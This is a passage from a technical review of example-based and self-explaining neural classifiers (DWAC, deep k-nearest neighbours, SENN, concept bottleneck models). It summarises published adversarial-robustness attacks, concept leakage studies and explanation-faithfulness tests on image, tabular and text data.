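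Arık and Pfister (2019), in *ProtoAttend*, measured these shares for a related classifier that also weights training examples. With weights that never reach zero, a typical Fashion-MNIST decision needed 712 examples to account for half of the total weight and 2,702 for 95 percent. With sparsemax, a function that sets most weights to exactly zero, it needed only 11 examples for 95 percent. Accuracy was 94.42 percent in both cases, compared with 94.74 percent for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, sparsemax reduced the number of examples needed for 95 percent of the weight from 1,898 to 16, and accuracy fell from 91.69 to 91.44 percent.

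Long lists therefore come from weights that get small but never reach zero, like those of the Gaussian kernel, and aren't inherent to predicting from weighted examples. However, ProtoAttend isn't a direct replacement for a DWAC, because it averages learned representations of the examples instead of their labels and passes the result through another layer. A user can see which 11 examples mattered, but can't recompute the prediction from their labels. Arık and Pfister also found that forcing the list down to one or two examples sometimes made them noticeably less similar to the input.

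### Why these examples, and who may see them

Card and colleagues concede that even the full list doesn't explain why the network gave the examples these weights. They claim only that the mechanism is far more transparent than softmax, and suggest building a DWAC on a network that is easier to interpret. Their text classifier, for example, computes an attention weight for each word, which controls how much the word contributes to the embedding. They propose that looking at the attention weights for a question and its closest neighbour could show which words made them similar, but they don't report trying it.

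The explanation also requires showing people the training data. Card and colleagues recommend DWACs for settings where this is acceptable, such as social science research, medical image analysis and customer feedback. Their Adult Income example explains one person's prediction with the age, occupation, marital status and race of five others. A bank that explained its loan decisions this way would disclose other customers' records. It could show only the labels and weights, and an applicant could still see from them how unusual the case was. But the applicant couldn't check whether the other cases were similar, and that check is the main reason to explain with examples.

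Card and colleagues did not test their explanations with users, leaving this to future work. They cite earlier research in which examples were effective explanations, but users of a DWAC must also interpret weights. A user shown three neighbours with weights of 0.994 might reasonably think they were nearly the whole basis for a decision, when hundreds of others contributed just as much.

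## Attacks on deep k-nearest neighbours, 2018 to 2021

Papernot and McDaniel proposed DkNN as a defence against adversarial examples as well as a source of explanations. DkNN counts the labels of neighbours at every layer, so an attacker needs neighbours of the wrong class in the early layers too. They expected that this would require changing what the picture shows, and that weaker attacks would leave neighbours with mixed labels, which would give the prediction low credibility.

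### The results of 2018

They first tried three standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that increases the network's error. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps, keeping the total change to each pixel within the same limit. That limit was 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 0.1 on GTSRB, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.

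| Images | Attack | Accuracy, network alone (%) | Accuracy, DkNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fast gradient sign | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| MNIST | basic iterative | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7 | 94.4 |
| SVHN | fast gradient sign | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| SVHN | basic iterative | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7 | 80.5 |
| GTSRB | fast gradient sign | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| GTSRB | basic iterative | 6.5 | 13.6 |
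| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0 | 74.5 |

DkNN did better than the plain network in all nine tests, but it recovered most of the lost accuracy only under the Carlini-Wagner attack. This is probably because all three attacks targeted the softmax output, not the neighbours' vote. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops when an image is just inside the wrong class, where many of its neighbours still have the correct label. The basic iterative method keeps pushing the image as far as its limit allows. The 94.4 percent is therefore weak evidence of how well DkNN would resist an attacker who knows about the vote.

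Most of the altered images had a credibility below 0.5, while under the first two attacks softmax often gave the wrong class a probability above 0.9. But many ordinary images also had a credibility below 0.5, especially in SVHN.

Papernot and McDaniel also tested an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against a specific defence. For each test image, they found the image from another class with the most similar first-layer output, then altered the test image to bring the two outputs closer together. The attack fooled DkNN on 19.6 percent of MNIST images when each pixel could change by at most 0.3, and on 70.0 percent of SVHN images when the limit was 0.1.

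Papernot and McDaniel replied that DkNN was not really making a mistake, even though 70 percent looks like a clear failure. They said the successful images had become ambiguous to people too, or plainly showed the wrong digit, and suggested that researchers define the size of an attack by human perception instead of pixel values. The sample images they printed partly support their description, but they did not ask anyone to label the altered images. The attack was also more demanding than necessary, because it tried to imitate one particular image in one layer, while an attacker only needs enough neighbours from any images with the wrong label.

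### Independent tests on handwritten digits

*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, a 2019 study by Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, dropped the unnecessary requirement. Their attack moves an image towards a group of training images from another class, in all layers at once. They assumed that the attacker knows the network, the training data and DkNN's settings, as is usual when testing a defence. They rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with the original design and 75 neighbours per layer.

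The table below gives the distortion of each change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In an MNIST image, turning four pixels from black to white produces a distortion of 2, and so does changing all 784 pixels by about 0.07.

| Attack on DkNN | Accuracy (%) | Mean distortion | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8 | – | 0.66 |
| 2018 adaptive attack, at most 0.2 per pixel | 88.9 | 2.66 | 0.08 |
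| new attack, at most 0.2 per pixel | 17.4 | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| new attack, favouring small distortion | 0.0 | 2.16 | 0.05 |
| 2018 adaptive attack, larger distortion | 50.0 | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| new attack, larger distortion | 0.6 | 3.38 | 0.38 |

The new attack reduced accuracy to zero with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the same as in 2018. The claim that successful attacks change the meaning of the image was only partly true. Some of the altered 4s had closed tops and could pass for 9s, and one 3 looked much like an 8. But when the attack limited the change to each pixel, it usually altered the whole image without noticeably changing its meaning.

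Credibility held up better than accuracy, though the attack was not designed to raise credibility. Most altered digits scored below 0.1, but rejecting every image below that threshold would still let through 28 percent of the altered digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.2, and 43 percent when the limit was 0.3. It would also reduce accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.15 percent, because credibility is a rank and some ordinary images always rank at the bottom.

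Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKnn*, extended the tests to more datasets. They trained a small neural network to predict the share of an input's neighbours in each class, then ran standard attacks on that network. With the basic iterative method, DkNN's accuracy fell to about 6 percent on MNIST, 10 percent on SVHN and 13 percent on Fashion-MNIST. In one comparison on MNIST, a credibility threshold of 0.5 would have caught 71 percent of the altered digits but also rejected 48 percent of the unaltered ones.

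Li and colleagues also report a mean credibility of 0.46 at a distortion of 3.0, compared with 0.10 at 3.48 for the earlier attack. This comparison overstates their advantage, because the earlier attack reached 0.38 at a distortion of 3.38 in the run that limited total distortion. Both results show that an attacker who accepts a somewhat larger distortion can produce many wrong answers whose credibility is not unusually low.

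### Why an attacker doesn't need the vote's gradient

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. A vote among neighbours gives these attacks no useful gradient, because a slight change to the image usually leaves the neighbours and the vote count the same, until one neighbour drops out and the count jumps.

This makes the vote hard to attack in the standard way, but small changes may still alter the result. The count depends on distances between embeddings, which change smoothly with the pixels. An attacker can therefore use a smooth approximation of the vote to find roughly which way to change the pixels, and check each result against the real vote.

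Other attacks need no gradient. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (June 2019), the two Berkeley researchers tested a neighbour vote in a single layer of a network. Their gradient attack struggled to find small changes that fooled one version, so that version appeared very robust. A much slower attack that used only the predicted labels then fooled it with a mean distortion of about 2.0. In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2021), Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues proposed a geometric search for attacking a plain neighbours' vote without a neural network. The search expands outwards from the input.

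An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better one may succeed with a smaller change. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) improved their attack, for example by updating the target images as the search progressed. They ran it on 100 correctly classified MNIST digits per model, and it succeeded on all of them. They also tested networks with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones.

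| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits (%) | Mean distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 98.8 | 1.40 |
| the same design with DkNN | 98.8 | 1.75 |
| the same design with neighbours in one layer | 99.1 | 1.52 |
| adversarially trained network | 96.5 | 2.83 |
| the same design with DkNN | 97.7 | 2.46 |
| the same design with neighbours in one layer | 98.7 | 2.30 |

DkNN makes an ordinary network somewhat harder to fool, but adversarial training helps far more. Adding DkNN to an adversarially trained network improves accuracy on ordinary digits but appears to make attacks easier. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks without DkNN faced a different attack, but the gain from neighbours clearly depends on how strong the attack is. In June 2019, a neighbour vote in one layer had seemed to raise the distortion needed to fool an adversarially trained network from 2.91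 to 3.04, but the better attack needed only 2.30 against a similar classifier.

Sitawarin and Wagner's conclusion about credibility was more favourable to DkNN. Their smallest changes produced very low credibility. A credibility of at least 0.275, with about 98 percent of the neighbours in the wrong class, required a mean distortion of 3.39, and a credibility of 1 required 4.03. Changes of this size were clearly visible and made the digit resemble the wrong class, much as Papernot and McDaniel had argued. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore consider credibility a potentially good filter for this kind of attack on MNIST, although they add that a better attack might prove them wrong.

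### What the neighbours show during an attack

In one example from the 2019 study, the original image is a 6, and its five nearest neighbours in each of the four layers are all 6s. After a successful attack, most of the neighbours are 5s. A user who asks why DkNN answered "5" would see correctly labelled training images of 5s that did determine the vote. The attack changed the neighbours by moving the image's embedding, so the explanation supports a wrong answer even though it is faithful to the decision rule.

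The neighbours in the first layer were generally 6s, which was still a clue, but almost every neighbour in the last layer was a 5. A user who sees only examples from the last layer, as with a DWAC, would miss this disagreement. Even with DkNN, an attacker who aims for high credibility has to change the neighbours in the early layers too, which removes the clue.

The list of neighbours can also change when the prediction doesn't. Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, point out that if two training images are almost equally close to an input, a very small change to the input can reverse their order. In a dense embedding, even tiny changes may alter the list. This is harmless if one image of a 6 replaces a similar one, but it matters more if a user relies on the details of a particular example, such as the history of the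 most similar patient. However, Ghosh and colleagues studied random noise, not deliberate attacks on the list.

### Why the conformal guarantee does not apply

An altered image breaks the exchangeability that the conformal guarantee requires, because the attacker constructs the image to get a particular result and can check its p-values against the calibration set before using it.

Suppose an attacker alters a 6 until all 300 of its neighbours are 5s. The nonconformity score of "5" is 0, so its p-value is 1. The score of "6" is 300, the highest possible, and its p-value is close to zero because almost every calibration digit has at least one neighbour with its own label. At a tolerated error rate of 10 percent, the predicted set contains "5" and excludes "6". If the attacker can do this to every image, the error rate is 100 percent. A larger calibration set would not help, because it would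 only give a more precise estimate of how scores are distributed for ordinary digits.

### Photographs and later defences

In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) moved the tests from digits to CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They applied DkNN to adversarially trained networks, with five neighbours per layer and usually one or two layers. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks from 2019 reduced DkNN's accuracy to between 51 and 61 percent, depending on the layers used. A new attack, based on a closer approximation of the neighbours' vote, reduced it to between 35 and 41 percent.

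Wang and colleagues also varied the number of layers that voted, which bears on the original argument for DkNN. Under the new attack, accuracy was 36.7 percent with one layer, 41.0 with two, 41.5 with three and with four, and 40.1 with five. A second layer helped a little, but further layers made little difference. The attacker didn't need to know exactly which layers voted. An attack on two layers left DkNN with 37 to 39 percent accuracy when DkNN used only one of them.

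Their defence adds a term to adversarial training that keeps attacked images close to their own class in a hidden layer. With two voting layers, it raised DkNN's accuracy under the new attack from 41.0 to 45.9 percent on CIFAR-10, but only from 34.5 to 35.8 percent on Imagenette. For one photograph of a truck, the attack changed the class of four of the five neighbours with standard adversarial training, and of only one with the added term.

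The vote itself may still help a little on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was 31.7 percent accurate under a strong standard attack, and DkNN with one layer was 36.7 percent accurate under the attack designed for it. With the new defence, the network reached 40.4 percent and DkNN 43.6 percent. These results therefore support only part of the 2018 claim. DkNN has a small advantage in some tests, most of which depends on how the network was trained, and its credibility score makes attacks on MNIST easier to notice. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy, so their results don't show whether credibility would also expose altered photographs.

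In their June 2019 paper, the Berkeley researchers proved that some predictions were robust by combining a single nearest neighbour with a network that strictly limits how far a change in the input can move the embedding. If the embedding never moves further than the input, and the nearest example of the predicted class is at distance 1 while the nearest example of any other class is at distance 3, no distortion below 1 can change the prediction. On MNIST, they guaranteed 80 percent of predictions against distortions of up to 0.5, and 36 percent against distortions of up to 1. The average guaranteed distortion was 0.86, about half of what the 2020 attack needed to fool DkNN on an ordinary network.

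## Whether the concepts of self-explaining networks can be trusted, 2019 to 2026

An attack on DkNN changes both the prediction and the neighbours. With a SENN, an attacker can also change the explanation alone and leave the prediction the same. Haizhong Zheng, Earlence Fernandes and Atul Prakash showed this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* by attacking the concept values, which the stability penalty of 2018 does not protect.

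### Changing the concepts without changing the answer

They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, using code from its original authors. Given an image $x$ of a 9, say, and a target image $x_t$ of a 2, their attack searches for an altered image $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x^*) - h(x_t) \rVert + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_y(f(x^*), y)$$

The first term falls as the concept values of the altered 9 approach those of the 2. The second term is the classification loss for the correct label, which keeps the network's answer at "9". The weight $\lambda$ balances these two terms and is unrelated to the stability penalty. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a fairly generous limit that allows a black background to turn dark grey.

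In the example they print, the network still classified the altered image as a 9, but its concept values were close to those of the 2. To see whether this was typical, they computed three distances between lists of concept values for every test image:

- from the unaltered image to the nearest image of the same digit
- from the unaltered image to the nearest image of a different digit
- from the altered image to the nearest target image of a different digit

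The concept values of unaltered images were much closer to those of the same digit than to those of any other. After the attack, an altered 9, for example, tended to have concept values closer to those of some other digit than an ordinary 9 has to the most similar 9 in the test set. If anything, the comparison put the attack at a disadvantage, because it had only 100 random target images to choose from, while the search for the nearest image of the same digit covered about 1,000.

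Zheng and colleagues did not show the explanations to anyone, so we don't know how many people they would mislead. A user who saw only the relevance scores might not notice the attack, because it hardly changed them. Zheng and colleagues had expected the scores to become those of a 2 as well, and they left it to later work to explain why this didn't happen.

If a SENN gives an altered image of a 9 concept values that resemble those of a 2, but the relevance scores are still those of a 9 and the sum still favours "9", then the relevance scores probably decide the answer. A network with constant concepts would behave the same way. The result only suggests this, because the attack favours altered images that keep their label, and their concept values resemble the target's without matching them exactly.

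### Why the stability penalty allows the attack

The stability condition ties the relevance scores to the concept values, but it doesn't tie the concept values to the input. The measure of instability has the same gap. If a tiny change to an image shifts the relevance scores by 0.1 and the concept values by 5, the instability is 0.1/5, or 0.02. If the concept values shift by only 0.1, the instability is 1. A concept encoder that is very sensitive to small changes in the input can therefore make a SENN look more stable. The penalty in the training loss doesn't prevent this, because it is zero whenever the relevance scores are constant, however steeply the concepts change.

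Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a model that Li, Liu, Chen and Rudin published in 2018. It learns a set of typical examples, or prototypes, that it can display as images. It computes the distance from an input's embedding to each prototype and predicts from a weighted sum of these distances. The weights are the same for every input, so the measured instability is exactly zero.

The attack increased an image's distance to the prototypes of its own digit and reduced its distance to the others, again while trying to keep the prediction. These are the distances for the five examples in the study:

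| Digit | Nearest prototype of the same digit, before | Nearest prototype of the same digit, after | Nearest prototype of another digit, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

In four of the five cases, the nearest prototype after the attack shows the wrong digit. The altered 2 is closest to a 0, so a user would read that the image looks most like a 0 and that the network has therefore called it a 2. Over the whole test set, the altered images were about as far from the prototypes of their own digit as from those of the closest other digit.

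Zheng and colleagues suggest two remedies, adversarial training of the concept encoder and a new condition that limits how much the concepts can change relative to the input. Either should make the concepts more stable, but a stable concept can still be meaningless, as it would be if it had the value 1 for every image.

### What two student groups found when they rebuilt the method

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a post by graduate students, reports that they matched the published accuracy but found few explanations that made sense. They wrote their own code partly because the public implementation seemed to have a major bug, which the post doesn't describe. If Zheng and colleagues used code with the same bug, it could have affected their measurements for SENN, but not their explanation of the cause, which follows from the formulas, or their result for PrototypeDL.

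The students blame the poor explanations partly on how a SENN displays its concepts. They argue that showing the images with the highest values is arbitrary, since one could equally show those with the lowest values and interpret the same concept differently. A single concept may also mix several properties, such as the thickness and roundness of a digit. The sparsity penalty doesn't stop concepts from overlapping.

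Their fix, DiSENN, replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE, which represents each concept in an input as a range of likely values instead of a single point. A penalty pushes the concepts towards statistical independence. Users can change a concept's value step by step and see how the images the decoder produces change. In one example, a round blob gradually opened into a 7 and then became a diagonal stroke. This shows more of a concept than a grid of top examples, but the students found that their concepts still overlapped.

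A second group, in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, used two such autoencoders. The first learns style, such as handwriting slant, and passes it to the decoder of the second, so the second doesn't have to store style among the concepts. Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was similar to a SENN's. The group also plotted the concept values of 4,000 images and saw apparent breaks in the original SENN's concept space, which fits the finding that small changes to an image can move its concepts a long way. Their version had a smoother space and produced more recognisable digits when they added noise to the concept values, but its concepts were not clearly better separated.

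Both projects were small and relied on visual inspection of the explanations. In both, SENN's accuracy was reproducible on easy data, but its learned concepts were the weak part.

### How a concept can carry more than its name

The meaning of concepts is easier to study when they have names, as in the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. People label the training examples with concepts, such as "black wings" for photographs of birds. One network learns to predict these labels, and a second predicts the class from the first network's outputs. The explanation seems trustworthy because the concepts have agreed meanings and the second network receives no other input.

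Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a concept-learning model's predictions can depend on information other than its named concepts. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on MNIST images that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no". Someone who knew only these values could do no better than guess, but the model was right 69 percent of the time.

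Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the first network gives these probabilities for "is a 4":

| Image | "Is a 4" | 100 × value − 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.040 | 3.0 | odd |
| 7 | 0.020 | 1.0 | odd |
| 8 | 0.005 | −0.5 | even |
| 0 | 0.002 | −0.8 | even |

All four values mean "not a 4" and would be identical if rounded. But 9s and 7s look slightly more like 4s than 8s and 0s do, and the second network can use these small differences to tell odd digits from even ones. The concept then has a relevance of +100 for "odd". A user would conclude that being a 4 is strong evidence that a number is odd.

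This is information leakage, in which a concept value carries information that its name doesn't suggest. It occurs because the probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so the value records every image's position along one direction, even far from the boundary. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same mechanism as a projection of the data into fewer dimensions that preserves some of their structure. In the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the "is a 4" values had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' position along the direction in which they varied most. That position alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

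The first network learned its concepts before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so its training did not reward leakage. Even meaningless concepts, defined by random planes through the data, carried useful information, and the amount grew with the number of concepts.

Leakage is worse when an important concept is missing and the two networks train together. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. They gave the model concepts for only the first two. When exactly one of those is positive, the answer depends on the third number, so the true concept labels allow an AUC of at most 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, counting ties as half.) The model reached 0.999, so its two concepts must have carried information about the third number.

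The obvious remedies helped less than expected. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed concept to absorb the missing information, but it didn't do so reliably, and the named concepts still leaked. They also tried concept whitening, which removes correlations between concepts, but uncorrelated concepts can still carry information about each other. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would prevent the leak in the table above, but with enough concepts, even rounded values can reveal a lot about an image, just as a series of yes-or-no answers can identify a person.

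### How far this applies to a SENN

These results don't carry over directly to SENNs. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes leakage as extra structure in the learned values beyond the true concepts, but a SENN's learned concepts have no names or correct values to compare against.

The mechanism still applies, because a SENN's concepts are also continuous numbers and train together with the rest of the model. The reconstruction term even rewards the concept encoder for storing as much about the image as it can in a few values. A user who looks at the grid of top examples may decide that a concept means "diagonal stroke". The grid leaves out low values, however, so if differences among them separate 0s from 8s, the model can use those differences and the user can't see this.

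In a SENN, information can also influence the class without passing through the concepts, which a strict bottleneck model does not allow. The network that computes the relevance scores receives the whole input, so the scores can carry information that the concepts do not. Preventing leakage through the concepts would not stop this.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against preventing leakage, because a complete list of concepts is rarely available and a model with an incomplete list has to be inaccurate if it has no leakage. For example, such a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list lacks the concept "scales". In an experiment on bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy than others when concepts were missing.

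Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds correctly when a person corrects its concepts. For instance, if a radiologist tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, its diagnosis should improve. The paper proposes training models to predict well both when all the concepts have their correct values and when the network has to estimate them.

This is a reasonable standard for a tool that works with an expert. It is weaker as a standard for explanation, because a user still can't reconstruct the prediction from the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if concepts are missing. That seems too strong, because if the class depends only on the concepts, they account for the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong because "scales" was not on the list.

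The defence is also hard to apply to a SENN. Nobody can correct the value of Concept 3 without knowing what it represents, so nobody can test whether the model responds properly to corrections.

### Giving the concepts names

Most later work has moved towards named concepts. Of the 26 concept-based models listed in Ji and colleagues' 2025 survey, 17 learn from labelled concepts, five combine labelled and unlabelled concepts, and four need no concept labels. Three of those four use large language models, which can generate concepts in words, so a SENN that learns its concepts from images alone is now unusual.

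Labels are less convenient, because someone has to choose the concepts and mark them in thousands of examples. Using language models avoids much of this work, but Espinosa Zarlenga points out that the resulting classifiers still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. This approach also needs concepts that people can express in words and a model that knows the subject, which may not exist for specialised medical or industrial data.

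*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021), by Sarkar and colleagues, adds a concept module to an existing type of image classifier, along with other components needed only during training. Users can choose how much supervision to provide, including none. The paper reports better results than its baselines on all the datasets tested, with little overhead.

Little is lost because the model keeps its usual feature extractor and classifier at prediction time and adds a concept module to produce the explanation. If the classifier can reach its answer without that module, the explanation may not match the decision, as with post-hoc methods. Supervision can give the concepts a meaning, but it doesn't solve this problem.

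Other researchers have tried to learn better concepts without naming them. *C-SENN* (2022) combines SENN with contrastive learning, which usually trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image and different representations to different images. This addresses the weakness that Zheng and colleagues exploited, although random alterations are easier to resist than deliberate ones.

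Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn say in *Q-SENN* (AAAI 2024) that early versions of SENN lack accuracy and general applicability. SENN's weak result on CIFAR-10 supports them. They report that Q-SENN works on more complex image datasets and keeps most or all of the accuracy of an ordinary network. This removes one objection to self-explaining networks for images, but accuracy doesn't show whether people interpret the features correctly.

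### Going back to the original features

The other way to avoid doubtful concepts is not to learn any. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, train a network that writes a separate linear model for each input, using the original columns of a table. ("Mesomorphic" is a term from chemistry for an intermediate state, and refers to a model that is both deep and linear.) For class $c$ and features $x_1, \dots, x_M$, the score is

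$$z_c(x) = w_{c,0}(x) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{c,m}(x)\, x_m$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The contribution of feature $m$ is $w_{c,m}(x)\,x_m$. This is a SENN with the raw features as concepts, but the training loss is different. Instead of the stability penalty, it has a term that adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, which keeps them small and pushes many of them towards zero.

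Kadra and colleagues tested the method on 35 classification tasks with up to 539,383 rows. It performed significantly better than logistic regression and single decision trees. Its results did not differ significantly from those of an ordinary network of the same design or of CatBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees. This evidence is much broader than the handful of small tables on which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SENN, and it suggests that networks can give explanations of this form with little loss of accuracy on tabular data.

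The method is also fast, because one pass through the network produces both the prediction and the explanation. This took 0.02 seconds on the Adult Income data, while SHAP took 565 seconds to explain the ordinary network. On the same data, the method ranked capital gains as the most important feature overall. A list of contributions shows the feature directly, whereas readers of the DWAC's list of neighbours had to guess what role capital gains played in one prediction.

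The results on explanation quality are more mixed. Kadra and colleagues used artificial datasets and several measures, including faithfulness, for which the best possible value is 1.

| Artificial data | Mesomorphic network | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.882 |
| piecewise | 0.841 | 0.990 | 0.929 |
| non-linear | 0.621 | 0.970 | 0.796 |

Across all five measures and three datasets, the mesomorphic network and Kernel SHAP each had the best value seven times, including ties. But on faithfulness the mesomorphic network was ahead only on linear data, where an ordinary linear model would be enough. The comparison is imperfect because SHAP and LIME explained a different network.

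A built-in explanation can score only 0.621, probably because its coefficients are computed for one particular input. If a test changes a feature, the network also computes new coefficients, and the explanation doesn't show how they will change. The stability penalty, which the mesomorphic network lacks, was meant to reduce this error.

Kadra and colleagues argue that their network learns to give similar inputs similar linear models anyway. They tested this on a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons, which the network classified without errors. When they applied one point's linear model to its ten nearest neighbours from each class, it classified 84 percent of them correctly. With 200 neighbours from each class, it classified 77 percent correctly, while guessing would give 50 percent. The linear model is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to how the network classifies nearby points.

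Dropping the stability penalty has become normal. Ji and colleagues note that later models in the SENN framework depart from its original constraint, and their table gives SENN as the only example of a model that ties the coefficients to the gradient. Other models require the weights to be positive and sum to one, or allow only a few features to contribute. These rules keep explanations short, but they don't ensure that a coefficient reliably shows what would happen if the feature changed.

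Recent uses of SENN also tend towards data whose inputs already have names, as in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*. That paper's formula for the stability of explanations compares changes in the model's output with changes in the concepts. The attack by Zheng and colleagues would barely affect this measure, because it changes the concepts greatly without changing the predicted class.

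*CoxSE* (2026) applies SENN to survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as death or relapse. The standard Cox model assumes that each risk factor has the same coefficient for every patient, whereas CoxSE uses a network to set the coefficients for each patient. A doctor can understand an explanation in terms of age or blood pressure without interpreting a grid of pictures, but the explanation still doesn't show why age counts for more in one patient than in another.

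## Tests of whether similar examples explain a prediction, 2018 to 2026

A list of similar training examples can fail to explain a prediction because the classifier didn't use them to reach its answer, or because a person learns nothing useful from them. Researchers have tested for the first failure by computation and for the second by asking people to judge a classifier's predictions. Most of these tests examined neighbours in an ordinary network, not DkNN or DWAC.

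### Neighbours that take part in the prediction

DkNN and DWAC predict from the neighbours' labels. A network with a softmax layer predicts without using those labels, so looking up the neighbours afterwards shows only which examples the network represents similarly, and their labels may differ from the network's prediction.

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, measured how often a network's prediction matched the label of the nearest training image at each of several layers. They used 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, agreement rose from 96.2 percent in the first layer to 99.8 percent in the last. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 32.8 to 88.1 percent.

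Searching only among examples of the predicted class, as in the "basketball" case, avoids these awkward cases, but the neighbours then seem to support every answer, including the wrong ones.

### DkNN on text

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) tested DkNN on six text datasets, with tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones and sorting questions by topic. They used two common types of network and retrieved 75 neighbours per layer with an exact search instead of hashing. Replacing softmax with DkNN lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on any dataset, similar to its effect on images.

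They did not use the neighbours as the explanation, however. They used them to score the importance of each word. Their measure, conformity, is the share of all the neighbours that have the predicted label. If $c(y \mid x)$ is the conformity of label $y$ for a text $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word, the importance of that word is

$$g(w_i) = c(y \mid x) - c(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Suppose a network with five layers retrieves 375 neighbours for a film review, and 360 of them are positive, so the conformity is 0.96. If deleting the word "charismatic" reduces the number of positive neighbours to 240, the conformity falls to 0.64, and the word's importance is the difference, 0.32.

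Wallace and colleagues compared this score with two others, one that does the same calculation with the softmax probability and one that uses the gradient to estimate the effect of deleting a word. In film reviews averaging 20 words, conformity highlighted an average of 3.65 words, the softmax probability 5.79 and the gradient 5.32. The extra words were often irrelevant, such as "fiction" in "an intelligent fiction about learning through cultural clash".

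Conformity also seemed to handle context better. In "talented and terribly charismatic", "terribly" is praise, but the other two methods counted it against a positive review. To check whether this was typical, Wallace and colleagues wrote 66 positive sentences containing phrases such as "terribly impressive" and ranked the words in each from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 with the gradient, 1.68 with the softmax probability and 7.9 with conformity.

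These results show that conformity produces explanations closer to a human reading, but not that they are more faithful. The softmax classifier may treat "terribly" as a bad sign, in which case an explanation that reports this is correct. The short lists of words may also come partly from the way conformity works. It is a count, so it changes only when a deletion replaces some neighbours with others that have a different label. Wallace and colleagues found that if a review expresses its opinion in four ways, deleting any one of them may barely change the count, and then no word appears important.

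A test on SNLI provides somewhat better evidence. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences had habits that give the answer away, such as writing a contradiction by saying that someone was sleeping. Earlier researchers had listed the words most strongly associated with each answer. Wallace and colleagues looked at 15 of these words and found that 14 ranked as more important when measured by conformity than by softmax probability, while "nobody" tied. The average rank of "cat" was 1.42 with conformity and 3.62 with softmax.

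If the network relies on these words, conformity is the better way to discover it. But the list shows only that the words would be useful shortcuts. It doesn't show how much this network used them. The two scores also describe different classifiers, since one explains a vote and the other explains a softmax layer.

Wallace and colleagues examined DkNN's neighbours for film reviews and SNLI and found none that a person could interpret. They mention this only briefly, but it is the most important finding for DkNN. The neighbours determined each prediction, and counting them helped to find important words, but reading them did not explain the prediction. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) raises a similar concern about the rule in general, that when examples have many features, the neighbours may be too complex for people to interpret directly. It therefore studies other ways of explaining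 the rule, such as counterfactuals, which show how an input would have to change to get a different answer.

### Neighbours in language models

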